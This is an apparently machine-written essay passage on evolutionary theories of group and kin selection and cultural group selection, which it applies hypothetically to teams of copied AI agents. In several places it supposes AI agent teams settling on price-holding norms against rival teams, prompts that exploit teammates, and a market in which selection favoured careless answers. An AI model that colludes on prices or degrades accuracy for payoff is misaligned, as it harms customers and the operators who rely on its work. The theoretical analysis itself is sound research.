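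Repeated migration would eventually make all groups alike, but in small groups chance keeps creating differences, because some members happen to leave more copies than others. In the standard model, which goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, these two effects balance when F is about 1/(1 + 2M), where M is the number of newcomers a group receives in each round. This version of the formula applies to individuals with one parent, such as copied agents. As long as newcomers make up a small part of the group, F is about a third with one newcomer per round and about 9% with five. The threshold for B/C is then roughly 2M. Among AI teams, reassigning agents would count as migration, and so would giving every team the same pooled notes.

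Cooperation that produces disproportionately large benefits when several take part is an exception. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) models many groups of fixed size, with migration among them and competition both within and between them. Even when altruists are rare overall, some groups will contain several by chance. If altruists achieve much more together than separately, their gains in those few groups can outweigh their losses elsewhere. F is an average over all groups, so it does not reflect how valuable the unusual ones are. Beheim and Bell note the same limitation in their own analysis, where F no longer sufficiently summarizes how the groups differ once payoffs stop rising linearly with the number of cooperators.

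### Norms that members have reason to keep

The B/C condition describes a norm whose followers lose the same amount whatever their groupmates do, but for many norms the loss depends on what groupmates do. In a team that has settled on M, an agent that says Q does worse, so selection within the team maintains the norm. In a social dilemma, a fine like the one discussed earlier similarly makes C negative, as long as cooperators are common and somebody is willing to impose it. Selection within groups then doesn't oppose selection between them, which only has to favour some of the norms that groups already maintain over others.

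A higher F can help or hinder norms like these. Beheim and Bell extended the Price equation to games in which the payoff of a behaviour depends on how common it is in the group. For example, suppose M is a slightly better convention than Q. An agent using M earns a payoff of 1.1 times the share of its group that uses M, and an agent using Q earns a payoff equal to the share that uses Q.

Separating M users from Q users slows the spread of M, the better convention, when it is already common, but lets it spread when it is rare. When 60% of all agents use M and every group has the same mix, M users earn 0.66 and Q users 0.40, so M spreads quickly. If some groups are all M and the rest all Q, M users earn 1.1 and Q users 1.0, so M spreads more slowly because Q users no longer meet the M majority. When only 30% of agents use M, M users in identically mixed groups earn 0.33 and Q users 0.70, so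 M disappears. In separate groups, M users still earn 1.1 and Q users 1.0, so M spreads.

Beheim and Bell find a similar pattern for norms that assign different roles, which Smaldino thought most work on cooperation had neglected. Their example is whale hunting in Lamalera, Indonesia, where a hunt requires a harpooner, a helmsman and someone to bail, as well as a sailmaker, a carpenter and a blacksmith. A high F would mean boats full of harpooners and boats full of helmsmen. Specialists spread faster in mixed groups, where each can find the others they need. In social dilemmas, by contrast, a higher F always strengthens selection for the behaviour that benefits the group.

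For AI teams, this makes premise 3 easier to satisfy for some norms than for others. Holding prices because rival teams hold theirs may be self-enforcing if any team that undercuts the rest soon loses money as a result. Passing clients on to others at one's own expense is not self-enforcing, so it would need a high F, a low C or an operator that copies whole teams.

### Groups that split

The Price equation describes one round at a time and takes the differences between groups as given. Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, modelled a population that produces those differences itself. It has m groups of at most n members, who play a social dilemma within their group in which a cooperator gives up c of its own payoff to add b to another member's. At each step, one individual from the whole population reproduces, more likely one with a high payoff,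 and its offspring joins its group. When a group outgrows n, a randomly chosen member usually dies. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, with each member assigned at random to one of the new groups, and another randomly chosen group is removed to keep the number of groups at m.

Only individuals reproduce according to their payoffs in this model, but groups with more cooperators grow faster and so split more often. Traulsen and Nowak found that selection favours cooperation if

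b/c > 1 + n/m

Here "favours" means that a single cooperator in a population of defectors is more likely to take over than it would be if payoffs made no difference.

The condition follows from a short calculation. Because splits are rare, each group becomes all cooperators or all defectors long before it divides. The lone cooperator must therefore take over its own group, and then that group's descendants must replace all the others. When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, an advantage or handicap counts in proportion to the number of rivals to be replaced. Inside the group, the cooperator has n − 1 rivals. Each earns c + b/(n − 1) more than the cooperator, which bears the cost c and has one fewer cooperator to benefit from. The total handicap is c(n − 1) + b. A group of cooperators then has m − 1 rival groups and an advantage of b − c over each, for a total of (b − c)(m −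 1). The advantage exceeds the handicap when b/c is greater than 1 + n/(m − 2), which is almost the same as 1 + n/m if there are many groups.

With 2,000 agents in 200 groups of up to ten, this kind of cooperation can spread if its benefit is only 1.05 times its cost. With 20 groups of up to 100, the benefit has to be about six times the cost. If an operator reassigned agents to random groups every round, it could not spread at any ratio, because the cooperator gets none of its own benefit back. It can spread when groups split rarely because, by the time a group divides, its members are all alike and F is close to 1.

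The low thresholds depend on the model's assumptions, above all weak selection. A lone cooperator can take over a group of defectors only by luck, and its handicap must be small enough for luck to overcome. If cooperators reproduce at 80% of the defectors' rate, one cooperator has about a 3% chance of taking over a group of ten, compared with 10% if the rates were equal. In a group of 100, its chance is about one in 20 billion. An operator that shuts down its worst-earning agents every month is selecting strongly, so a lone cooperator would almost never take over a large team. But cooperation might not have to spread this way in teams of AI agents. Agents in the naming game reached agreement by adjusting to one another, without reproducing, and a prompt can give a whole team the same habit from the start.

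Splitting must also be rare compared with turnover inside the group, or groups will divide while still mixed. Migration must be very low, since one defector that moves into a group of cooperators can start converting it. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that Traulsen and Nowak's model, like others in the field, also assumes that every group competes equally with every other. If new groups mainly displaced their neighbours, a successful cooperative group would often push out its own relatives, and cooperation would gain little. This assumption nearly holds in a firm that ranks all its teams on one list, but not where teams compete only for clients in the same city and most of their rivals are copies of themselves.

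### Counting agents or counting groups

Biologists use "group selection" in two senses, which John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished in 1988 and the philosopher Samir Okasha later developed. In the first, a group's success is the number of offspring its members leave, and the group matters as the environment they live in. The example of 80 and 20 cooperators uses this sense, with 1,720 agents coming from one group and 1,180 from the other. In the second, a group's success is the number of daughter groups it founds, and selection changes the proportion of groups of each kind. If the same two groups divided into new groups of 100, the first would have 17 daughters and the second nearly 12.

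The two counts can differ. A firm that expands a successful team of ten agents to 1,000 adds as many agents as a firm that makes 99 copies of the team, but it ends up with one group instead of a hundred. Frank describes an example from the palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen, who studied genera of mammals. Genera of large mammals last longer, but genera of small mammals produce new genera fast enough to multiply more overall. Within a genus, however, evolution tends towards larger bodies. Counting the animals in each genus would not reveal this conflict.

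Biologists use the two senses about equally often. Of the 81 studies that Martins and Nomura could classify in one comparison, 36 treated groups mainly as settings for individuals, 36 treated them as things that multiply or die out, and nine did both. Some theorists doubt that the distinction always marks two separate processes, and Traulsen and Nowak's model has elements of both. Martins and Nomura still find the distinction useful for clarifying what is changing and whose success is at issue.

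Whether a norm spreads usually depends on the number of daughter groups, not the number of individual offspring. Suppose the advertising firm copies each of the ten agents in its best team and places each copy in a different team. The best team now has many individual offspring. But if its success came from a shared convention, each copy is alone among agents that follow another one. If agents behave as they did in the naming game, a lone user of Q in a team that says M will soon say M too. A norm that rests on punishment would also be lost, because one agent cannot fine nine others for something they all do. Counting individuals is enough only if each agent keeps the behaviour in any team, as it would if the behaviour came from a line in its system prompt about handing over difficult clients.

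Daughter groups must also resemble their parents. Van Valen's approach, as Frank presents it, gives a simple measure of how closely. If copying a group loses the trait with probability μ, and groups without the trait are less successful by a fraction s, then the share of groups that lack it settles at about μ/s. Suppose 2% of new teams fail to pick up a norm of restraint, and teams without it produce 10% fewer daughter teams. About a fifth of all teams will lack the norm, however long selection continues. If 10% or more of new teams fail to pick it up, the norm will eventually disappear, even though teams that have it are always more successful.

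## Theoretical objections to group selection

Critics of group selection mostly accept the Price equation and the conditions that follow from it, but they dispute what those conditions show. They had animals and human societies in mind, and some of their arguments lead to different conclusions when applied to teams of agents that an operator can copy.

### Kin selection under another name

Birch and Okasha (2015) describe W. D. Hamilton's rule as the central principle of kin selection theory. Under this rule, a gene for helping spreads if rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1 for identical twins, one half for full siblings and 0 for strangers.

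West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) argue in *Social semantics* that group selection explains nothing that kin selection cannot. They reason that the two methods always agree about when cooperation spreads, and that kin-selection models are usually easier to build, interpret and test. They conclude that biologists have good reason to prefer kin selection and no reason to treat group selection as a separate or more general process. Their criticism is aimed at modern models, which divide selection into parts within and between groups. They regard Wynne-Edwards's older version as refuted, and complain that people keep using the respectability of the new models to defend it. *Sixteen common misconceptions about the evolution of cooperation in humans* (West, El Mouden and Gardner, 2011) addresses similar confusions in research on people.

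The first premise is easy to check for the kind of cooperation discussed so far. Cooperators gain overall if B × F is larger than C × (1 − F). If a cooperator gives up c to create a benefit b that its whole group shares, B is b − c and C is c, so the condition becomes

(b − c)F > c(1 − F)

bF − cF > c − cF

bF > c

The last line is Hamilton's rule, with F, the between-group share of variation, in place of relatedness. In the example of two groups with 80 and 20 cooperators, b is 10, c is 1 and F is 0.36. Cooperators gain because bF, which is 3.6, is larger than c.

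F includes the cooperator among the recipients, since it gets back its own share of the benefit, b/n. A biologist can instead count only the other members by using r = (nF − 1)/(n − 1), which is zero in random groups, and reducing the cooperator's cost to c − b/n. The others then receive b(n − 1)/n in total, and the condition is again bF > c.

Multilevel selection and kin selection give the same answers, but they can classify the same behaviour in opposite ways. Suppose agents work in random pairs, and a cooperator gives up 1 to create a benefit of 3, which the pair shares equally. The cooperator gets back 1.5, so it ends up 0.5 better off than if it had defected. A defecting partner, however, gets 1.5 without giving anything up. In multilevel terms, selection within pairs opposes cooperation and selection between pairs favours it. In kin-selection terms, relatedness is zero and the cooperator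 is acting in its own interest. West and colleagues object that the multilevel terms obscure the difference between helping others and helping oneself.

The biologist David Sloan Wilson, who published his first model of group selection in 1975, argues in ProSocial World's *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017) that theorists can overlook group selection through an "averaging fallacy". They average a trait's success over all groups, find that the trait spreads, and credit individual selection. But the average already includes any effect of selection between groups, so it can't show that there was none.

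A model by West and colleagues shows how much can depend on this choice of words. Each member of a group has one unit, which it can keep or contribute. Suppose there are ten members and each contributed unit becomes three, shared equally. A lone contributor gets back 0.3 and ends up poorer than everyone else in its group. Suppose, though, that richer groups are more likely to survive. By the model's formula, if one contribution makes the group more than four times as likely to survive, the contributor does better than it would in a group where nobody contributes. Agents whose operator shuts down the poorest teams could face these conditions. Contributing would then spread without any relatedness, and whether to call the process group selection would be partly a matter of taste.

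Samir Okasha and other philosophers reply that two calculations can give the same total but differ in how well they explain its causes. An article published by Oxford University Press (2015) points out that biologists want causal explanations, but the formulas they argue over are usually statistical.

Under the earlier payoffs for pairs, for example, a single agent earns most by exploiting a cooperator, but a pair earns most in total if both cooperate. One firm ranks agents individually but pairs each agent with a copy of itself. Another firm pairs agents at random but ranks and copies whole pairs. Cooperation spreads at both firms. If both then shuffle their agents into new pairs every month, defection takes over at the first firm, because cooperators there had prospered only by meeting each other. The shuffling changes nothing at the second firm, which was already pairing agents at random.

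Either vocabulary can express the difference. A kin selectionist would find high relatedness at the first firm and a direct benefit to the cooperator at the second, where it shares in its pair's success. To learn this, an observer would need to know which agents work together and what the firm copies, not just that the number of cooperators is rising.

However, looking for causes may not settle the argument in favour of group selection. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, regards kin selection as a causal analysis too, and holds that theorists can always divide a total effect into causes in more than one way, depending on their aims. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich compares the choice to picking coordinates for a satellite's orbit. An engineer could measure the satellite's position from a passing meteor, but measuring from the centre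 of the Earth makes the problem far easier. In ProSocial World's *Clash of Paradigms* (2012), Wilson likens the theories to two languages and quotes agreement from David Queller, who has spent his career on inclusive fitness.

Andy Gardner and David Sloan Wilson still disagree about whether kin selection or multilevel selection is the better language for difficult cases. According to Jonathan Birch's summary in *Master Class*, on Wilson's website, Gardner considers kin selection mathematically richer and better at handling populations with distinct classes, such as workers and queens. Wilson expects the multilevel approach to do better when the effects of several individuals don't simply add up.

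Redundancy therefore doesn't threaten premise 3. If selection between teams can outweigh selection within them, an equivalent statement about relatedness must also be true. The kin-selection version is useful for AI agents because it leads to a practical question: how likely is a teammate to carry the same trait? The agents don't need a common ancestor, since West and colleagues use "kin selection" for any case in which partners share the relevant gene, whatever the reason. Relatedness is much the same for most genes in an animal family, but two AI agents can have identical weights and entirely different prompts, so their relatedness can be 1 for one trait and 0 for another.

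### When a group has adaptations of its own

A biologist can accept that selection acts between groups and still doubt that it makes groups well designed. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), treat a group adaptation as a trait that selection has shaped as if the group were an agent trying to maximise its own reproductive success. They show mathematically that selection reliably works this way only if there is no selection within the group. Since selection within groups is substantial in most species, they conclude that group adaptations are rare, even though selection between groups is common.

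Their proof compares the effects of selection with what a group would do if it were trying to succeed. They list six ways the two should match. For example, if every group is already doing as well as possible, no new variant should be able to spread. If all groups fall equally short, some possible variant should be able to spread. If groups differ, genes should become more common in proportion to how well their groups do.

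All six hold for clonal groups, whose members are genetically identical, because selection within the group has no differences to act on. Four hold where members differ but something gives them all the same expected success, a condition Gardner and Grafen call repression of competition. Honeybee colonies come close to this condition because workers destroy eggs that other workers lay. None holds in the general case, where members differ and compete.

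Repression is not enough because variants that work well together may never end up in the same group. Suppose a team would earn more if one agent proposed prices and another checked them, but would earn less if only one of them changed. While both variants are rare, they will seldom land in the same team, and selection can leave every team with the worse arrangement. A clonal group avoids the problem because a single genotype specifies what all the members do. An operator that copies whole teams, with each member's prompt intact, also avoids it, because the right combination has to arise only once before it can multiply.

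Defenders of group selection object that this sets the standard too high. Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober hold that being a superorganism is a matter of degree, and that a trait is a group adaptation to the extent that it evolved through selection between groups. Clarke's *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality* treats the dispute as one between two perspectives on adaptation. No species wholly lacks selection within groups, but Gardner and Grafen themselves consider it reasonable to speak of group adaptation where such selection is negligible, as in some insect colonies.

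The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2012), in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, suggests that because many parasites reproduce asexually, the whole strain inside a host could count as one individual. The evolution of milder parasites, like the myxoma virus, may then not need an analysis in terms of groups. By the same reasoning, a team of exact copies of an AI agent might be a single large agent. Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew, in a comment published alongside Tooby's, argue that internal conflict doesn't rule out function at a higher level. Genes within one body sometimes work against each other, yet anatomists rightly explain the shape of the human pelvis by how it helps people walk. Similarly, some worker bees try to lay their own eggs, but many features of insect colonies, such as the cooling systems of termite mounds, make sense only as serving the colony.

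Henrich's more direct answer for norms is that selection within groups can be absent because each group has settled into a stable state, even without clones or policing. If everyone in one team says M and everyone in another says Q, neither team contains any variation for selection to act on, and any further change in the shares of M and Q comes from differences between the teams. Conventions and norms that members enforce can therefore satisfy Gardner and Grafen's main condition, at least approximately, but an agent's habit of giving away commissions cannot, because its teammates can exploit it without penalty.

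Copies of one model look like an ideal clonal group. Members of the team do not differ in any trait carried in the weights, such as a general readiness to share information, so selection within the team cannot act on those traits. But if every team runs the same model, selection between teams cannot act on them either. The comparison with clones helps only where different teams run different models, and an operator or buyer chooses between the models by how well teams of copies perform. Weights could then evolve to suit the team, in the full sense that Gardner and Grafen require.

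Agents built on the same model resemble clones only in their weights, and most of what an operator varies lies outside the weights. All twenty agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market had identical weights, yet they competed, and the prompts that led to short answers replaced the others. If an operator deletes one agent and keeps a teammate built on the same model, no weights are lost, but the deleted agent's prompt and memories may be lost permanently. Selection can therefore favour a prompt that exploits teammates, even when the agents have identical weights.

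An operator could make the team more like a clone by starting every new team from a single agent's prompt and notes. An animal similarly begins as one cell, which keeps the cells of its body genetically alike apart from new mutations. The team's members would grow less alike as they accumulated different memories, until the next restart.

Gardner and Grafen also hold that policing is a cause of group adaptation, not an example of it, because a group can't evolve as a unit until something has suppressed the conflict inside it. Biologists must then explain where policing in animals came from. For AI teams the explanation can be trivial, because an operator who copies whole teams gives every member equal success as a side effect.

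Critics of group selection also argue that a trait that makes a group more successful is not a group adaptation unless selection shaped it for that effect. A team of agents might, by chance, agree on a profitable way of handing off clients. That arrangement would become a candidate for group adaptation only after teams that used it had multiplied more than the others.

### Pinker's tests

In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, Pinker (2012) argues that group selection fails to explain why individuals are inclined to sacrifice themselves for their group. He also argues that it adds nothing to ordinary history when used to explain why some groups have successful customs and institutions.

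At the level of individuals, Pinker applies the familiar argument about subversion from within to people born with a tendency to die for their group. He expects sacrifice to result instead from manipulation, through means such as conscription, indoctrination and orders for soldiers to shoot any comrade who failed to advance. In his view, organised groups win wars, and they need not be altruistic.

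This objection does little to weaken the case about AI agents, which concerns norms rather than generous motives. Agents that hold their prices only because teammates would otherwise punish them are still following a norm. Pinker can separate what soldiers inherit from what commanders do to them, but when an operator copies a team of AI agents, the new team can receive both the coercive instructions and the agents that obey them.

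His argument about customs and institutions is harder to answer. Its premise is that natural selection explains the appearance of design only because of a particular mechanism. Things make copies of themselves, random errors creep in, and the errors that lead to more copies accumulate over many generations. "Random" here means blind to consequences, so that a mutation is no more likely to arise because it would be useful. Pinker finds three parts of this mechanism missing from the history of cultures:

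- **Copies.** People judge a culture's success by its size, wealth or power, not by how many copies of it exist in a population of groups.
- **Blind mutation.** Leaders and other innovators design new institutions to solve problems they have noticed.
- **Descent.** The success belongs to the original group and not to a long line of descendants.

He concludes that cultural group selection is a loose metaphor. Saying that steel-belted tyres succeeded through "tire selection" would likewise add nothing to saying that they were better tyres.

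Human societies mostly do badly on these tests. The Roman Empire grew by conquering its neighbours, not by repeatedly splitting into smaller empires that came to outnumber the others, and no one argues that monotheism spread because monotheistic groups divide more often. Wilson offers a better example for the mutation test, one that Henrich used in a debate. In one region of New Guinea, most villages have at most 300 people, but one is five times larger because its religion keeps the villagers interacting on a larger scale. There is no evidence that they designed the religion for that purpose, and it seems to have come together haphazardly. That is close to a blind mutation, but a single large village still fails the tests of copies and descent.

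Pinker accepts that selection can work without genes. He grants that it would apply to groups that split, passed on their group traits faithfully, mutated blindly and competed for places in a population of groups. He also counts genetic algorithms as real selection. In these, a computer repeatedly copies and randomly alters pieces of code and keeps the versions that score best.

Selection among teams of AI agents can closely resemble a genetic algorithm. If the advertising firm closes its 20 worst teams every month and replaces them with copies of the best, a team's success is the number of its copies among the 200. The firm selects teams by earnings, which is a human standard of success, but whoever writes a genetic algorithm also decides what to reward. If the firm instead adds agents to its best team, the resemblance is weaker, because the team grows, as Rome did, rather than being copied.

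To pass the test of descent, the firm has to repeat the selection over many rounds. Pinker compares a single round of sorting to a river that wears away soft rock and leaves hard rock behind, which can be explained without Darwin's theory. After a year of monthly rounds, though, many of the surviving teams would be copies of copies, and their norms could have built up from changes that were each too small to notice.

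Mutation in these populations differs from biological mutation. A language model that rewrites a prompt does not make random copying errors, since it draws on what it has learned about how prompts work, and its changes may be aimed at improving the prompt. In Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition, accuracy rose, which suggests that the rewording itself pushed prompts towards accuracy. Pinker worries that when mutations have a direction, they may produce the design and leave selection with nothing to explain. Selection still had something to explain in this experiment, because accuracy fell when bankruptcy determined which agents were replaced. The market rewarded careless answers, which the rewording was not aimed at producing.

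An operator could instead show a model last month's earnings and ask it for a more profitable prompt. The model might infer that teams earn more when they hold their prices. Every team could then adopt the norm in the same month, without any team having multiplied at another's expense. The norm would be just as troubling, but it would come from reasoning rather than selection.

### Replies to Pinker, and Tooby's support

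Henrich rejects the tests themselves, pointing out that theorists of cultural evolution have never needed exact copies or blind mutation. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book, which helped to found the field, contains 38 models, 19 of which deal with continuously varying traits that learners copy with any amount of error. Other early models combine imitation with individual insight, so theorists can study how much each contributes. *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, a response by defenders of the theory to their commentators, requires only that groups meet what are in effect Lewontin's three conditions.

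Henrich has the better argument on this point, because selection can act on variants that somebody designed, as it does when customers drive badly planned firms out of business. But Pinker's test still helps in judging how much of the outcome is due to selection. The more information the rewriting model has about which norms raise payoffs, the less selection is needed to explain why those norms appear.

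Henrich also argues that the theory adds something to history. He cites Peter Turchin, whose formal models of history include competition between groups and predict, among other things, when and where empires will emerge. To show how thinking about groups can guide research, Henrich describes a model by the economist Samuel Bowles in which social norms reduce differences in success within groups and so make it easier for altruism to spread through conflict between them. Researchers can see from the model that they have to measure how genetic variation is divided within and between groups, how far norms even out success, and how often groups kill one another's members. A historian of the advertising firm might report that its best teams held their prices. A theorist could also predict that a form of restraint that disadvantages those who practise it would spread more slowly if the firm started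 moving agents between teams, and the firm could test this prediction.

Richerson replies, in a passage quoted in *Labelling cultural group selection* (Collins 2012), that neighbouring human groups usually differ much more in culture than in genes. Intermarriage carries genes between groups very effectively, but customs less so. This answers the old objection that migration makes groups too similar for selection to act between them, but it does not meet Pinker's demand for copies and descent.

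The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Collins also quotes, accepts most of Richerson's account but not its name. In his view the things that multiply are "groupishness memes", pieces of culture that make people cooperate and punish defectors, not the groups themselves. Similarly, if a note recommending restraint is copied from one team of AI agents to another, only the note has reproduced. If the operator copies the whole team, both have. Copying between teams could spread a note that agents readily copy, even if it does nothing for the teams that receive it.

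Tooby takes Pinker's side, mainly because "group selection" has so many meanings that people who use it talk past one another. He accepts that groups can do useful things together, but people who hunt in groups may all eat better, in which case individual selection explains why they do it. He expects traits that benefit both the group and the individual to evolve far more easily than traits that benefit one at the expense of the other. He also considers it significant that nobody had established a clear case of a human genetic trait that selection opposes within groups but favours between groups. The same reasoning suggests that self-enforcing norms are the most likely to spread among AI teams.

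He also doubts that levels of selection nest, with individuals inside groups and groups inside populations. One person belongs to a family, a coalition and many separate partnerships, and each may favour different behaviour. This may be even more true of AI agents. An agent that sells advertising belongs to its team, but it may also have the same weights as agents working for a rival firm. Selection favours hard bargaining if operators copy the teams that beat their rivals. But if buyers choose models by how much their agents earn on average, it could favour weights whose copies bargain less hard with one another, even when they represent opposing sides.

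## Cultural group selection in human societies

Human societies are the best-studied case in which selection between groups may have shaped norms. In societies of millions, people often cooperate with unrelated strangers they will never meet again. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich have argued for decades that competition between groups explains much of this cooperation. Their hypothesis, cultural group selection, is that this competition selects for socially learned traits such as norms and institutions. Darwin proposed an early version in *The Descent of Man*, arguing that a tribe whose members were loyal, brave and ready to help one another would defeat most other tribes. In the modern version, the tribes differ mainly in their customs, and the customs of successful tribes spread.

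Cultural group selection requires that people learn norms from their own group, that groups differ in their norms, and that these differences affect which groups succeed. These are Lewontin's three conditions applied to societies.

### How groups stay different

Supporters of cultural group selection answer the old objection about migration with seven mechanisms that can keep cultures apart even when people move between them:

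- People imitate and teach accurately. Children copy even the steps in a demonstration that achieve nothing, which chimpanzees tend to skip.
- People conform, preferring to copy whatever is common around them.
- Many customs are conventions, so a newcomer does best by adopting the local one.
- Group members punish those who break local norms.
- People copy the prestigious. When many people learn from a few, the quirks of those few can set a whole group apart by chance.
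- Dialect, dress and other markers help people to recognise whom to imitate.
- Institutions are hard to borrow, because outsiders seldom see all the rules working together and nobody can try them out alone.

Conformity can preserve differences between groups despite migration. Suppose there are many large groups, and everyone says M in half of them and Q in the other half. In each round, every group exchanges a tenth of its members with the population at large. If newcomers keep their old habits, the between-group share of variation, F, falls from 1 to about 0.12 in ten rounds. If everyone instead follows the majority among three random groupmates after each exchange, F settles at about 0.96. In a group that says M, the first newcomers reduce M's share from 100% to 95%, and copying brings it back to 99%. Under this rule, groups stay different as long as they exchange fewer than a third of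 their members per round.

Fast learning does not always help cooperation. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* that culture adapts fast and that, where several outcomes are stable, fast adaptation leads different groups to settle on different outcomes. They were responding to models by Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues, in which cultural evolution can narrow the conditions for cooperation. The two results are compatible, because fast learning makes newcomers conform to a self-enforcing norm but also leads people who imitate high earners to abandon costly cooperation.

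Some customs last long enough for societies to inherit them. In 1995 Guglielmino, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues compared 47 traits across 277 African societies. Family and kinship customs closely followed the ancestry of each society's language, as they would if new societies kept the customs of the ones they split from. House types and the division of labour between the sexes owed more to borrowing from neighbours. Companies can inherit in a similar way. Steven Klepper and Sally Sleeper found that firms founded by people who left established laser manufacturers took on capabilities of the parent firm.

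### Why punishment can keep almost any norm in place

Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any norm, whether or not it is good for the group. Suppose ten villagers are each expected to give up 2 units a season for a ceremony that benefits nobody. If each of the other nine fines a shirker half a unit, the shirker saves 2 units but loses 4.5 in fines, so everyone takes part. The sums would be the same for guard duty that protects the whole village, or for a rule against selling grain to outsiders below an agreed price, because they do not depend on how the norm affects the group or anyone else.

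Imposing a fine also costs the punisher, say, 0.1. A villager who leaves the fining to others saves that amount, and if everyone does so, the norm collapses. The villagers can prevent this by also fining anyone who fails to punish, who would then save 0.1 but lose about 4. Once everyone complies, the system is cheap to maintain because nobody has to impose fines. Starting it is much harder. A lone punisher among nine shirkers fines each of them 0.5, which is less than the 2 they each save by shirking. At least five punishers have to act together to make shirking a net loss.

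Experiments confirm that people use punishment to support different norms. In a public goods game, each player can keep some money or put it into a pool, which the experimenter increases and shares equally among all players. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the game in 16 societies and let players pay to fine one another. In the societies with high cooperation, players mostly fined those who contributed little. In some others, they also fined those who contributed most, and cooperation stayed low.

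Punishment can maintain different norms in different groups, which gives selection between groups something to act on. One village may punish people who skip guard duty while its neighbour punishes people who skip a useless ceremony, and this difference may decide which village survives a raid. Because punishment can sustain useless norms as well as useful ones, strong enforcement of a norm is not evidence that selection between groups favoured it.

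### Three ways for a norm to spread

A norm that helps a group can spread between groups in three ways. Groups that have it may grow, found daughter groups and replace groups that lack it. Members of less successful groups may imitate it. People may also leave unsuccessful groups for successful ones and adopt the norm when they arrive.

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of societies in New Guinea to estimate how often groups died out or were absorbed by other groups. At those rates, a norm that benefited its group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

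Critics consider group replacement too slow to explain much of human history. Supporters reply that societies have grown larger and more complex only gradually over the past ten thousand years, and that imitation and migration can spread norms faster. Both points are fair, but replacement cannot explain a norm that spread within a century or two unless groups disappeared much more often than in New Guinea.

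The process looks less slow when measured in generations, since 500 to 1,000 years is 20 to 40 generations of 25 years each. If a norm spreads from 1% to 90% of groups in that time, the ratio of groups with it to groups without it grows by roughly 20% to 40% per generation. A firm that selected among teams of AI agents this strongly every month would get the same result in 20 to 40 months.

The synthetic dye industry illustrates imitation. British firms made the first synthetic dyes, but German firms drew on university chemists, set up the first industrial research laboratories and dominated the world market by 1900. British and American firms and governments later copied the German laboratories on a large scale. In an experiment on migration by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, participants readily left groups without punishment to join groups that had it.

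Neither of these processes requires a group to reproduce, so both would fail Pinker's tests for genuine selection, but they can change which norms are common just as much. Imitators must also be able to see what made another group successful, as British manufacturers could with the laboratories. Sometimes the slower process has the larger effect. Michael Hout and colleagues found that changes in the relative size of American Protestant churches during the twentieth century resulted mainly from differences in birth rates and less from conversion.

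### How much do human groups differ?

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared the cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries. Their cultural data came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. Cultural F was about ten times genetic F. *The cultural group selection hypothesis*, a notice on the Cognition and Culture website, quotes their view that the true cultural differences are probably even larger. A tenfold difference matters because a norm's benefit B must be 99 times its cost C for the norm to spread when F is 0.01, but only nine times when F is 0.1.

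Survey answers may not predict costly behaviour well, though. Someone can tell an interviewer that cheating on taxes is wrong and still cheat. Research on trust gives conflicting results. Edward Glaeser and colleagues found that Harvard students' answers to questions about trust were only weakly related to how much money they entrusted to a partner in an experiment, whereas Ernst Fehr and colleagues found a strong relationship in a broad sample of Germans.

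Supporters can point to groups that differ in how they use real money or goods. Beheim and Bell cite a study of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, that found large differences between camps in contributions to a public goods game. But games can also mislead. According to *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (2016), earlier studies of small-scale societies found little connection between anonymous games and how people cooperate in daily life. The game matched daily life better when the researchers adapted it to forager life, with players sharing resources among people they knew.

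Another problem is that F can be high where there are no distinct groups. One of the 27 commentaries on cultural group selection published together in 2016 called for analyses that take geography into account. Suppose everyone at the northern end of a long valley follows a custom, no one at the southern end does, and the share falls steadily in between. If a researcher divides the valley in the middle, 75% of northerners and 25% of southerners follow the custom, which gives an F of 0.25. That is higher than the values between most neighbouring countries, even though the people just either side of the line are almost identical. Selection between groups would require the two halves to succeed or fail as units.

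### Ecology, demography or culture?

Groups may also differ because they live in different conditions. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace (2011) studied villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people in India, using a public goods game with money and another game with salt. Differences between villages accounted for 4% of the variation in how much money people contributed. Lamba and Mace considered this comparable to the 12% that Henrich's team had found between societies in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. If villages that share a culture differ about as much as cultures do, local ecology and demography may explain variation that researchers had attributed to culture.

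Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, replied that 12% is three times 4%, and that the comparison was also wrong. In the second phase of their project, they measured people's offers in three games and, in two of them, the lowest offers people would accept. Differences between societies accounted for 10% to 38% of the variation, while differences between communities within the same society accounted for only 2% to 5%.

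They also objected to comparing different games. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, differences between villages accounted for 27% of the variation in the public goods game and 13% in the ultimatum game. The gap between the two games supports their objection, but the size of the village differences also supports Lamba and Mace, because it suggests that the village may sometimes be a more important unit than the ethnic group.

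The reply's other main argument is that norms can adapt to local conditions. A society that depends on hunting large animals may develop strict rules for sharing meat. Behaviour would then vary with ecology across societies, even though individuals learned the rules from each other. This is a good answer to those who treat ecology and culture as alternatives. But it does not show that groups were selected, because each society might have worked out suitable rules for itself.

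Who moves at marriage is a similar case. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* (2015) reports games with 720 people in 36 villages, which differed in how commonly women moved away from home. Whether a bride moves to her husband's village is a matter of custom, although a demographer might attribute the link between dispersal and cooperation to migration and kinship.

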